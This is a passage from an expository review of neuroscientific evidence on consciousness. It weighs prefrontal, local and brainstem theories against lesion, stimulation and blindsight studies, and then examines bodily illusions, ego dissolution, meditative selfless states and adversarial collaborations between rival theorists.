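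The remaining prefrontal activity may not last as long as the experience. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, Block notes that three laboratories found only a few hundred milliseconds of prefrontal and parietal activity while people looked attentively at a picture for up to a second and a half. If seeing required a continuing prefrontal copy, people should have stopped experiencing the picture partway through, but they don't report this. Some researchers have replied that vision may consist of brief samples that merely seem continuous. This reply creates a problem for prefrontalists, because most of their evidence depends on taking reports at face value. Lau can more easily reply that a pointer to the visual representation could persist after any prefrontal copy had faded. Block agrees that, with pointers, higher-order and workspace theories would not require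 perceptual content in the prefrontal cortex.

### The bored monkey

A monkey with nothing to do but watch stripes drift one way and then the other may think about them. Prefrontal activity could then reflect those thoughts, even if the monkey isn't asked to report what it sees. Block calls this the bored monkey problem.

Defenders of the monkey experiments reply that successful decoding would require the same thought at the same moment on every switch, which boredom is unlikely to produce. Block answers that the categorisation could be automatic. Michel finds the boredom explanation implausible, but suggests that the prefrontal cortex might compute confidence in each percept whether or not the task requires it, which would be a similar confound.

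Block thinks an experiment by Sergent and colleagues shows the problem is real. They played two French vowels in noise while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In some sessions, participants identified the vowels. Near the threshold for hearing, activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the vowel either spread widely or did not, with few cases in between, and it predicted whether people would report the vowel. In other sessions, where the vowels were irrelevant, a less extensive pattern of activity also appeared, which still seemed to include some prefrontal cortex. Sergent and colleagues call this pattern the "global playground".

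In these passive sessions, the experimenters sometimes asked what was on the participant's mind. Only 19 percent of answers were "the sound", but people gave this answer more often when the playground had been active. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the activity predicted awareness. Block points out that the question was about people's thoughts, so the activity may reflect thinking about the sound rather than hearing it. He adds that people could identify some of the vowels about 95 percent of the time when asked to, yet mostly said that other things were on their minds when they had no task. Perhaps they heard those vowels in the background, as a lecturer hears a garbage truck outside while answering a question.

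The first point is sound, but the second is less certain, because people who can identify a vowel when they listen for it may not hear it while doing arithmetic.

For realists, experience is something beyond what a person thinks about a stimulus, so an ideal experiment would remove the thought and keep the experience. Illusionists have no reason to expect a clean separation, because automatically categorising the stimulus might be part of seeming to have an experience. Neither view predicts where in the brain the process will be.

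### Imagined and real patterns

Lau's theory requires a mechanism that determines whether activity in the visual system reflects the world. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant only one trial, because people quickly learn that real stimuli sometimes appear. They found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, so it cannot simply subtract what it has imagined.

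Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes a 2025 fMRI study in which Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the mechanism. Participants watched visual noise and imagined stripes sloping left or right. Half of the time, faint stripes really were there. As in the behavioural experiments, people were more likely to report the pattern they were imagining. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain near the temples, seemed to reflect the sum of imagery and perception. Its strength predicted whether people judged a pattern real, even when the pattern was only imagined. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex next to the frontal lobe, appeared to turn this "reality signal" into a decision by comparing it with a threshold.

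Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, say that higher brain regions monitor the fusiform signals, as higher-order theories require. A localist can argue that the experience arises in the fusiform gyrus and that the insula is involved only in giving the answer, because participants had to make a judgement on every trial. The two leading sparse theories also disagree about what the signal is. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast Lau's dedicated signal for reality with Fleming's model, in which the main cue is the vividness of the representation.

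Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether things seem more or less real. That would test whether the fusiform signal is a cause of the judgement. Disrupting the monitoring region while leaving the fusiform signal alone would be a better test of Lau's theory. Lau would expect the stripes to look different, while a localist would expect them to look the same, even though the person would be worse at saying whether they were there.

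### Blindsight

Almost every theory has an explanation of blindsight after damage to primary visual cortex (V1). Much of the early evidence came from a monkey called Helen. A year after the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed her V1, she seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then his student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he sat with her and offered treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. She still had the older visual pathway from the eye to the midbrain.

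*Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* (2026) points out that a monkey cannot say that it sees nothing. Michel cites an experiment by Kato and colleagues that offers a substitute for such a report. Monkeys with blindsight searched for a target in the blind part of their visual field. They looked at the target and then kept searching, as if they did not know they had found it.

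Kozuch, in *A new low*, argues that recurrent processing explains blindsight well. Without V1, the usual feedback loops cannot form, but signals still travel through structures below the cortex to areas such as V5, which processes motion. Higher-order theorists say instead that the surviving signals lack the right higher-order representation. They cite a study of a patient known as G.Y., which compared trials on which he was aware of a stimulus with trials on which he was not but performed about equally well. The two kinds of trial differed in prefrontal activity, as in Lau and Passingham's experiment.

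All these explanations assume that the patients do not see, but some researchers suspect that they see dimly and are reluctant to call it seeing, like Ben in the signal detection example, who had a strict criterion but normal sensitivity. Recent studies give this some support. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* (2026) reports that performance and awareness were strongly correlated even before patients began six months of visual training, so classical blindsight may not describe most of them. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients sometimes reported seeing or otherwise sensing something in the blind field. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials, and one of them said, "I could sense there was movement".

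The other four rarely reported anything, and some of their reports came after they had moved their eyes towards the stimulus. A correlation across patients or trials is also compatible with some correct guesses being made without any experience. *Have I Been Touched?* (2024) mentions blindsight in people who have lost the cortex of a whole hemisphere, so remnants of V1 cannot explain every case. Probably many patients with blindsight have weak experiences, and some responses occur without any experience.

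If blindsight turned out to be weak experience in every case, higher-order theorists would lose their best-known example of good performance without awareness, and recurrent theorists would have to find feedback loops that work without V1. If blindsight is truly unconscious, it is a difficulty for Merker's claim that the upper brainstem supplies a simple point of view, because Helen's midbrain guided her around the arena without giving her, as far as anyone could tell, a view of it. This would not be a problem for Solms, who already holds that vision can be unconscious and bases consciousness on feeling.

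### Charles Bonnet hallucinations

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight, usually through eye disease, and see vivid patterns, faces or figures that they generally know are not real. Lau and Brown use the rare cases that follow damage to V1 as examples of experience without the right first-order state.

Kozuch argues that the usual pattern of cases fits localism. People who still have visual experiences after going blind have typically lost their sight through something other than damage to V1, as a localist would expect if V1 normally contributes to the feedback that makes vision conscious.

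To explain the exceptions, Kozuch separates two claims within recurrent processing theory: that feedback is essential, and that it must involve V1. He considers whether V2, the next visual area, might also play a role, and he generally amends the theory when lesion cases conflict with it. Giving up V1 is a significant concession, but it leaves the claim about feedback intact. In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome and found that hallucinations of colour or faces were accompanied by activity in the visual areas specialised for each. So at least some patients seem to have the first-order content. Lau and Brown would have a much stronger case if someone hallucinated vivid colours after losing every visual area that represents colour.

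### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

In old cases, people who had lost much of their prefrontal cortex still seemed to have experiences, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for experience. In 1930 a surgeon removed a large part of both frontal lobes from a New York stockbroker, whom the neurologist Richard Brickner later described. The man's judgement and self-control were badly impaired, but he could see and converse, and two neurologists once spent about an hour with him without noticing anything unusual.

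Michel argues that spontaneous reports such as this man's cannot refute prefrontal theories even in principle. In a higher-order theory, a patient who says she sees red must be aware of seeing red, so her report is itself evidence that the relevant mechanism survived. In a workspace theory, she must have accessed the information. This argument protects the theories' claims about mechanisms but makes their claims about location harder to test. If a scan showed that the region thought to contain the mechanism was gone on both sides, and the patient still described what she saw in detail, the natural conclusion would be that the mechanism is somewhere else.

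His other replies are more persuasive. People with complete damage on both sides rarely survive in good enough health to take part in experiments, so the published cases are milder than average. Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, add that the brain can rewire itself after an injury. It may also have two mechanisms that each produce the same kind of experience, in which case losing one would change nothing even if that one had been producing the experience before the injury. Patients may also not notice what they have lost. Michel cites estimates that between 19 and 88 percent of people who lose half of their visual field through brain damage are unaware of the loss. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is associated with poorer awareness of one's cognitive deficits, according to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026).

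Careful testing reveals deficits. In a 2009 study by Del Cul and colleagues, patients with prefrontal damage needed a longer gap between a stimulus and its mask, and the damage reduced their ratings of visibility more than their accuracy. Fleming and colleagues found in 2014 that damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy on a visual task, although their accuracy was normal. Higher-order theorists expect both results. A localist, however, can say that the patients see as well as before but have become worse at judging how well they see.

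Fritsch, Michely and colleagues (2026), in *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching*, studied perception in stroke patients without using visibility ratings. The patients watched a cloud of moving dots that looks like a rotating sphere. Its direction of rotation seems to reverse every so often, although the display stays the same. Eight patients with damage that included the right inferior frontal cortex saw each direction for an average of 19.3 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for 13 patients whose strokes had spared that region. The groups responded equally fast and were about equally accurate when the rotation really did change, so slow reactions or inattention are unlikely to explain the difference.

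The evidence is weak, however. A Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference by a factor of only 2.6, one alternative test fell short of statistical significance, and the frontal strokes were much larger. If the effect is real, it fits a predictive account in which visual areas register a conflict between the current interpretation and the sensory signals, and frontal cortex then triggers a switch. It would also show that prefrontal activity can influence what people see, rather than only following it. But the patients still saw a rotating sphere, so localists can argue that the inferior frontal cortex influences what people experience without being part of the basis of the experience itself.

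*Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* (2025) describes one patient who had trouble recognising static images after surgeons removed a tumour from the left frontal lobe. There were also subtle changes in visual areas farther back in the brain, so the frontal damage may not have caused the problem.

### Magnetic stimulation

Researchers can use transcranial magnetic stimulation to briefly disturb a small area of cortex in healthy people, before the brain can rewire itself. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied rapid bursts of pulses to the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Participants then identified shapes as accurately as before but rated them as less visible, and their ratings tracked their accuracy less well. The stimulation had produced relative blindsight, which is close to what a higher-order theorist would have predicted.

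Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2017 and found no impairment of metacognition in two experiments. They had excluded participants whose answers they considered unsuitable for a signal detection analysis. When they included these people, an impairment appeared, but they regarded it as an artefact of unstable data. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 that the exclusions were unjustified and had made a real effect harder to detect. Because the effect depends on which participants are included, it is weak evidence for either side. Even a reliable effect would not show whether the shapes had looked fainter or people had only rated them lower.

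Localists often cite an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh. A pulse over V5 usually makes people see a moving flash, but a second pulse over V1, about 25 milliseconds later, could prevent them from seeing it. Kozuch takes this as evidence that the flash depends on feedback from V5 to V1. A prefrontalist can agree that the feedback is necessary but deny that it is enough. As evidence for the prefrontalist side, Michel cites a study in which a pulse over the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing gaze, helped people detect faint stimuli that appeared 40 milliseconds later. This improvement is easy to explain as an effect on attention.

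### Electrical stimulation

Before some operations for epilepsy, surgeons stimulate the brain directly and ask patients what they notice. Stimulating sensory areas can change experience in very specific ways. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective parts of one man's fusiform gyrus, and he said the doctor in front of him had turned into somebody else.

Prefrontal stimulation rarely does anything comparable. Block and his colleagues found in a survey of the literature that, with some exceptions such as smells, prefrontal stimulation did not reproducibly disturb what patients were already perceiving. Patients reacted to it much as they would to a sham procedure in which they heard the equipment but got no current. Some prefrontalists reply that prefrontal neurons represent things in patterns spread over a wide area, so a local current would not create a coherent image.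 Block accepts this but asks why the current does not at least disturb how the patient sees the doctor's face. His question also applies to Lau's theory, since one would expect a damaged pointer to lose its target or point to the wrong one.

Michel replies that patients may fail to notice a change unless someone tests for it. When surgeons stimulated a nerve tract that ends in the lateral prefrontal cortex, one patient began to neglect one side of space. The surgeons discovered this only because they had asked him to mark the middle of a line. So the absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing changed, though it is still some evidence, because patients readily report changes when the current reaches visual areas. Prefrontalists have yet to show with a suitable task that stimulating the prefrontal cortex itself makes a face look different.

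Stimulating the cortex also rarely causes pain, the experience on which Devor and Baron base their case for the brainstem. Laure Mazzola and colleagues reported in 2012 that only about 1.4 percent of more than 4,000 stimulations of the cortex had caused pain, but the painful sites were concentrated in the posterior insula and the cortex beside it. If the cortex merely processed information about pain, we would not expect stimulating one particular part of it to hurt. A brainstem theorist could say, though, that the current acts on lower structures through their connections with the cortex.

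### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most of a child's cortex before birth, while the brainstem stays largely intact. Cottier writes that doctors often classify these children as being in a vegetative state, and so unconscious, because the cortex is missing. If doctors rely on that reason alone, they are assuming that consciousness requires a cortex, which is a theory these children could help to test.

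Merker spent a week with five of the families in 2004. He described children who smiled, laughed, fussed, cried, recognised familiar people and preferred certain toys or tunes. Cortical theorists can answer that remnants of cortex produce this behaviour. Merker replied that the children tend to hear better than they see, although the cortex that survives is more often visual than auditory. Cortical theorists can also answer that the behaviour may occur without feeling, as threat responses do on LeDoux's view. This is harder to rule out because the children cannot speak.

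These cases are strongest as evidence against the claim that all feeling requires a cortex. They are weaker evidence about adults with ordinary brains, because a brain that developed without a cortex may use its brainstem differently. Even if the children feel pleasure, an adult's pleasure might still depend on the cortex.

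## Bodily illusions and states in which the sense of self fades

Recordings and lesions mostly help researchers study whether a person sees or feels something. They help less in explaining why her experience seems to be hers and to come from a place inside her body. To study those features, researchers use illusions that change where a person's body seems to be, and they collect reports from people whose sense of self has faded.

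### A rubber hand

An experimenter produces the rubber hand illusion by hiding a person's hand behind a screen, putting a rubber hand in front of her and stroking both with brushes at the same time. According to Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, most people come to feel the strokes on the rubber hand and to feel that it is theirs, typically within 10 to 15 seconds. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described the illusion in 1998. Eight of their ten participants spontaneously wrote of the rubber hand as their own. In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the index finger of their hidden left hand. They stopped an average of 23 millimetres nearer to the rubber hand after synchronous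 stroking than before it, and 13 millimetres farther away after slightly mistimed stroking.

Predictive theorists explain the illusion as an inference about whether the strokes a person sees and the strokes she feels come from one event or two. Suppose the brain starts with odds of 1 to 9 that they come from one, and that a stroke she sees and feels at the same moment is three times as likely if they do. If the brain treats the strokes as independent evidence, each one triples the odds, so they are even after two strokes and 9 to 1 in favour of a single event on a single hand after four. Mistimed strokes lower the odds. Once the brain concludes that there is one hand, it combines the seen and felt positions, weighting each by its precision, so the hand seems to move. Slater and Ehrsson say that some of the variation in the illusion arises because people differ in how precisely they sense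 the position of their arms and how well they detect mismatched timing.

The size of the movement is harder to explain. If vision were four times as precise as the sense of position, fully combining the two signals would move the felt hand four-fifths of the way to the rubber one. But Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke point out in *Multisensory Perception and Bodily Self-Consciousness* that the felt hand usually moves only a few centimetres, a small part of the distance, and that the feeling of ownership tends to be weak. The brain may combine the signals only partly, or ownership and felt position may depend on different processes.

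In the rubber hand illusion, a person feels that a rubber hand is her own even though she knows all along that it isn't. Metzinger's theory leads us to expect this, because knowing that part of her self-model is wrong does not give her access to the processing that produces it.

### Seeing oneself from outside

During the rubber hand illusion, a person still feels as if she is sitting in her chair, whereas in an out-of-body experience she seems to float outside her body and look at it. Aspell and colleagues cite estimates that about 5 percent of people have had an out-of-body experience.

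In 2002 the neurologist Olaf Blanke and his colleagues induced an out-of-body experience in a woman with epilepsy by stimulating her brain near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. Weak currents made her feel that she was sinking into the bed or falling. With a stronger current, she said she saw herself lying in bed from above, but only her legs and lower trunk. Aspell and colleagues note that this region helps to combine vision, touch and balance, and that it was where lesions or seizure origins overlapped in several other patients with out-of-body experiences. They suggest that these experiences occur when the brain fails to combine these signals into a single representation of the body and its place in the room. The change from falling to floating is consistent with a role for balance, but one patient is limited evidence for a general theory.

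Two experiments in 2007 produced milder effects in healthy people, who wore headsets that showed live video of their own backs. In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, Ehrsson (2007) put two cameras, one for each eye, 2 metres behind a seated participant. Out of her sight, he touched her chest with one rod while moving another towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. After two minutes, the 18 participants agreed on average that they seemed to be sitting behind their bodies, and rejected unrelated statements.

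Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras. In 12 other people, this caused a larger skin conductance response, a sign of emotional arousal, after synchronous touches than after alternating ones. They also rated their anxiety higher, at 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6. Because synchronous touches might have simply taught them to expect a blow whenever something approached, Ehrsson tested 11 more people with a different comparison condition. He touched them on the shoulder of the body they could see, so that sight and touch still matched. The hammer again had more effect after the illusion.

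In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager (2007) shifted people's sense of location in the opposite direction. Participants stood and saw their own backs in front of them while an experimenter stroked their real backs. When the strokes they saw matched those they felt, they tended to identify with the body in front. The experimenters then blindfolded the participants, moved them, and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. The participants stopped too close to where the virtual body had been. According to Scientific American's *The Lab Route to Out-of-Body Experiences*, the illusion also worked with a fake body, but not with an object that didn't look like a body.

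Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke (2009), in *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, compared the two methods. Men lay face down on a table and watched video of their own bodies from a camera 2 metres above them. While an experimenter stroked their backs or chests, they imagined dropping a ball and pressed a button when they thought it would hit the floor. A shorter estimated fall time suggests that they felt closer to the floor.

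| Place of stroking | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Back | 736 ms | 833 ms |
| Chest | 792 ms | 820 ms |

Synchronous back stroking seems to have made people feel lower, closer to the body they saw below them. Lenggenhager and colleagues also conclude that synchronous chest stroking made people feel higher, but the times for the imagined fall support this only in comparison with synchronous back stroking. If people had felt higher up, the imagined fall should also have taken longer than with asynchronous chest stroking, and it did not.

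In both methods, people tend to locate themselves where they see the touch. This may be where they see the body or the place they see it from, so a person's apparent location can differ from her visual point of view. This is consistent with the idea that the brain uses several cues to estimate where the person is. But in all these illusions, there still seems to be someone, somewhere, having the experience. The experiments help explain why experience seems to come from a particular place. They do not show that experience requires a self-model, and a workspace theorist could accept every result.

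### How much is suggestion?

These experiments use asynchronous touch as a control, on the assumption that suggestion would affect both conditions equally. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) doubt this assumption in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*. They think some participants work out what they are supposed to feel and then, without realising it, make themselves feel it. They call this ability phenomenological control. People use it in hypnosis, and it differs from pretending because their experience really changes.

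Lush and colleagues measured hypnotisability in 353 students and tried the rubber hand illusion on them. In the group given no hints about what to expect, the illusion worked as usual. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement with statements describing the illusion was 0.9 after synchronous stroking and −0.7 after asynchronous stroking. The felt position of the hand shifted by 0.93 centimetres after synchronous stroking and 0.38 centimetres after asynchronous stroking. Among all the students, the more hypnotisable ones reported a stronger illusion. Hypnotisability accounted for 9 percent of the variation in reports but only 2 percent of the variation in the shift. Lush and colleagues had also told some students to expect a stronger illusion from asynchronous stroking, but the students were not convinced, so the study could not show that expectations cause the illusion.

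In reply, *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used the same data but subtracted the ratings for asynchronous stroking from those for synchronous stroking. Hypnotisability did not predict the difference. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of the students reported the illusion, and they reported it more strongly when the stroking was synchronous.

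In their reply to Ehrsson and colleagues, Lush and Seth (2022) object that people expect a stronger effect from synchronous than from asynchronous stroking, whatever their hypnotisability. Hypnotisable people could meet this expectation by changing their experience, and others by adjusting their answers, so both groups would report the same difference between conditions. They add that, in their statistical model, only about the most hypnotisable third of participants clearly agreed with the statement "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". Their explanation is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to refute because low hypnotisability no longer predicts a smaller difference.

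Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed the data, including the students' ratings of what they expected. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectation, and expectation hardly mattered. This counts against Lush and colleagues, although ratings made before the experiment may miss what people work out during it.

The best evidence for Ehrsson's side comes from experiments that vary the delay between the strokes. As the delay grows, the illusion gradually weakens, and it disappears beyond about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Neurons that combine sight and touch have a similar limit. Lush and Seth answer that expectations might affect these experiments too, and that nobody has checked. But a participant may barely notice a difference of a tenth of a second, so it is hard to see how she would form the right expectation about it. Suggestion probably adds to what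 people report, especially about ownership, without producing the whole effect.

This criticism applies more strongly to the full-body illusions, because the groups were small and the control conditions were obviously different from the illusion. Physiological measures do not remove the problem. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) argue in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* that people can guess the usual results for skin conductance as well as for ratings. Ehrsson's shoulder condition ruled out simple learning, but participants could still have expected the hammer to frighten them more after the illusion.

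*Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* proposes a more direct test. Experimenters would suggest to the most hypnotisable tenth of people that mistimed strokes produce the stronger illusion, then see whether the usual effect reverses. A reversal would show that suggestion can override sight and touch in such people, but not that it normally produces the illusion in everyone else. Either outcome would be compatible with predictive theories, which already hold that expectations shape the self-model. But after a reversal, predictive theorists would have to give up the claim that a match between sight and touch largely determines which hand seems to be one's own.

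### The heartbeat and the point of view

What people see can mislead them about which body is theirs, but the signals their brains receive from the heart come only from their own bodies. Each heartbeat is followed by a small response in the cortex, called the heartbeat-evoked response. Researchers detect it by averaging many segments of a brain recording, each aligned to a heartbeat.

In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues reported that this response predicts whether people see a faint striped pattern. Participants were more likely to see the pattern if the heartbeat-evoked response just before it appeared had been larger. Changes in the heart's own activity did not explain the result. According to *The Mind From Within*, a 2026 review, the idea behind this work is that activity tied to the heartbeat may give the brain information about the self that contributes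 to visual experience. By continually registering the body's organs, the brain would have a reference point for "here, in this organism" before the person had any thought about herself. The proposal is attractive because, if it is right, even a newborn could have a first-person point of view.

Later findings are mixed. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* reviews experiments in which the heartbeat-evoked response varied with how strongly people identified with the virtual body in a full-body illusion. Electrodes inside the brain picked up the same relationship in the insula. For touch, however, the effect on detection is reversed. *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* reports that people were less likely to detect a faint touch after a larger heartbeat-evoked response, because their criterion for saying "yes"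 became stricter. The paper's proposed explanation is that attention had turned inwards, towards the body.

The timing of a stimulus relative to the heartbeat also affects perception, in varying ways. People have more trouble seeing things that appear in time with their heartbeats, unless they have damage to the front of the insula. According to *Cardiac Signals Facilitate the Breakthrough to Awareness of Emotional Stimuli*, people feel weak touches and pain less while the heart contracts, but detect fearful faces more easily. *I sync, therefore I am* describes how the heartbeat-evoked response itself changes with arousal, attention to the body and empathy.

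So signals from the heart influence perception but do not generally help it, although one might expect them to if every experience needs them. Tallon-Baudry could reply that touch, unlike vision, competes with signals from inside the body. A more serious difficulty is that a participant who misses the stripes still has a point of view, from which she sees a blank screen. Comparing trials on which she sees the stripes with trials on which she misses them may reveal what helps a stimulus reach experience, but she is the subject of experience in both. To test the proposal about subjectivity, researchers would need a state in which the sense of being a subject weakens while perception continues.

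### When the self seems to disappear

High doses of psychedelic drugs sometimes cause ego dissolution, in which a person no longer feels distinct from her surroundings. Deane quotes a drug user who recalled "purely my sensory perception of my environment", which did not turn into needs, feelings or actions by a "me".

Some philosophers use such reports to argue against theories that base experience on self-modelling. If a person can have an experience only while her brain represents a self, experience should stop when that representation does. But people in ego dissolution report vivid experience and no self. Either their brains still represent a self in some form, or the theories are wrong. The argument also applies to several theories outside predictive processing. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts have the form "I, myself, am seeing red", Cleeremans thinks there is no experience without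 an experiencer, and Damasio bases experience on the feeling of one's own body. The argument is less of a threat to Graziano's theory, which separates the attention schema from the model of the self, and to integrated information theory, whose proponents already treat a sense of self as optional.

Deane explains ego dissolution by how people normally tell their own actions from other events. The brain predicts the results of a movement or deliberate thought, and attributes whatever it failed to predict to something else. He argues that on psychedelics, high-level predictions lose influence and sensory signals gain it, so the results of a person's own actions also become surprising, and the brain stops representing that person as the cause of anything. A narrower failure of the same kind might explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that their thoughts are not their own.

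Deane's reply to the argument is that something deeper than this sense of agency survives. Ego dissolution is intensely emotional, blissful when complete and often terrifying when incomplete. Deane takes this to show that the brain is still estimating how well things are going for the organism, and in his theory experience depends on that estimate. He attributes the bliss partly to weaker preferences, which the person no longer feels pressed to satisfy, and partly to sensory signals so precise that the brain infers it is learning a great deal. Aldous Huxley's fascination, while on mescaline, with the folds of his trousers would be an example of the second effect.

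The emotion is evidence that feeling persists, but not that feeling consists in an estimate of control. The drug user's account that Deane quotes also fits his reply badly, because the user recalled sensory input that did *not* turn into feelings. Deane concedes that ego dissolution may lack self-consciousness if the term means representing oneself *as* oneself, but he says his theory does not require self-consciousness in that sense, so the argument does not apply to it. This is consistent, but it weakens the theory's explanation of why experience seems to belong to someone, because the evaluation that remains need not seem to be anyone's.

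Depersonalisation tests the theories differently, because people with the disorder complain that they themselves feel unreal or detached, which presumably means their brains still represent a self. Their sense that their experiences are fully their own seems to have faded. If Guillot is right to distinguish awareness of oneself from awareness of an experience as one's own, ego dissolution may weaken the first and depersonalisation the second.

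Deane attributes both depersonalisation and psychedelic ego dissolution to a loss of expected control, so he has to explain why the first feels flat and the second can be ecstatic. He could say that depersonalised people keep their usual preferences but lose confidence that they can satisfy them, while psychedelics weaken the preferences themselves. This would also explain why partial ego dissolution is frightening, if people lose that confidence before their preferences weaken. The explanation remains a guess until someone measures confidence and preferences separately.

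### Awareness without anyone there

Metzinger's book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on accounts he collected from hundreds of people, mostly experienced meditators, of states that seem to leave even less of a self. He calls these states minimal phenomenal experience, or pure awareness. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025) summarises their common features. People are wide awake, but their experience has little or no conceptual content, sense of time or point of view. One person described "seeing seeing, or awareness of being aware".

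Metzinger suggests that the brain in this state models its "epistemic space", which is everything the person could currently know or experience, without including a self. On this view, a self-model explains why experience ordinarily has an owner and a point of view, but experience can continue without a self-model. Metzinger therefore keeps his account of subjectivity but gives up any claim that all experience has an owner and a point of view.

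The computational model expresses a similar idea in active inference. Its simulated agent estimates the state of the world, as ordinary ones do, but also its own settings, such as how much weight it gives to its senses, preferences and plans. When it gives these observations of itself high precision, it represents the process that produces its perceptions as well as the results, so the process is no longer transparent. If it also stops representing itself as a cause, the model predicts what the paper calls a "zero-person perspective". The equations show that the reports can be coherent, but the model's settings were chosen to match the reports, so the match cannot confirm the model. A more independent test could be whether meditators who reach this state become better at withholding impulsive responses.

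Another active inference account, which Deane quotes, explains selfless experiences as a rare mismatch between the self-model the brain uses and the self the person feels she is. During these experiences, a person still directs her attention and keeps her body upright, which on this account requires her brain to model her as an agent. She stops feeling that she has a self because her brain gives too little weight to the evidence for it. The brain briefly does something similar whenever a person starts to move, by turning down signals indicating that the body is still.

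This reply preserves the claim that experience requires a self-model, but makes it very hard to refute, since every living person has some model of her own body. And if a self-model can operate without a felt self, having a self-model does not explain why people usually feel like someone, so the theorist must also explain what makes the difference. Rosenthal has a similar problem. He can say that an unconscious "I" remains in the meditator's higher-order thoughts, but he then needs another explanation for why she seems to herself to be nobody.

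### Remembering having been no one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people say afterwards. Someone absorbed in a film may later remember nothing of herself in the cinema, but she may still have had a sense of sitting there. Similarly, a person who says "there was no self" may have noticed an absence at the time, or may only fail to remember a self. People could also remember an "I" that was missing from the experience, so their remembering these states as their own is weak evidence that the states seemed to be their own at the time.

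Expectations are another problem. Many meditators have studied traditions that teach that the self is unreal, and many people who take psychedelics have heard of ego dissolution. If phenomenological control can make a rubber hand feel like one's own, it might also make the self seem to vanish. The experience would be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence of what the drug or meditation does by itself.

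During the state, experimenters could check whether the brain still dampens the sensations that a person's own movements cause, or whether heartbeat-evoked responses change as the sense of self fades. If both stayed normal while the person reported no self, that would give some support to the idea that the brain can model a self without the person feeling like one. If both collapsed while the person still perceived clearly, that would count against theories in which experience requires a bodily self-model.

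Neither result would settle whether the experience was still *for* someone. Zahavi and Kriegel use "for-me-ness" to mean much less than a sense of being a person with a body and a past. A meditator could lose that sense while her awareness was still present to her. She might then sincerely report that there was no self, because she had no other way to describe the experience. A realist holds that there is a fact about whether this minimal subject remained, even if no report can reveal it. An illusionist would instead ask which of the brain's representations had changed, and why that change led her to say there was no self.

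## Adversarial collaborations between rival theorists

Researchers who already favoured a theory ran many of the experiments that support it. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, cite a review in which support for a theory often depended on the researchers' choice of methods. Adversarial collaborations are meant to prevent this. Rival theorists agree beforehand on an experiment, on what each theory predicts and on which results would count against it. Researchers with no stake in the theories then collect and analyse the data.

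Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded five such projects on consciousness, most of them unfinished when their researchers last reported on them:

| Project | Theories compared | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Cogitate | Workspace; integrated information | First experiment published in April 2025; only partial results from the second by February 2026 |
| Monkey and mouse study | Workspace; integrated information | Protocol published in February 2026, without results |
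| First-order against higher-order | Recurrent processing; HOROR; perceptual reality monitoring | Some behavioural results; brain imaging under way in February 2025 |
| INTREPID | Active inference; neurorepresentationalism; integrated information | Collecting data, according to protocols published in December 2025 and January 2026 |
| ETHOS | Several higher-order theories | Designing and piloting experiments in March 2025 |

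Most of these experiments are about the contents of perception, such as whether someone sees a face or how colourful the edge of a scene looks. INTREPID comes closer to subjectivity because some of its experiments concern the act of looking and the felt layout of space, both of which relate to a person's point of view.

### Scoring predictions by confidence

Predictions can be judged more finely than pass or fail if theorists say in advance how likely they think each result is. Suppose one theorist gives a result a probability of 0.8 and a rival gives it 0.5. If the result occurs, it favours the first theory by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 0.62. If the result does not occur, that favours the second theory by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1.

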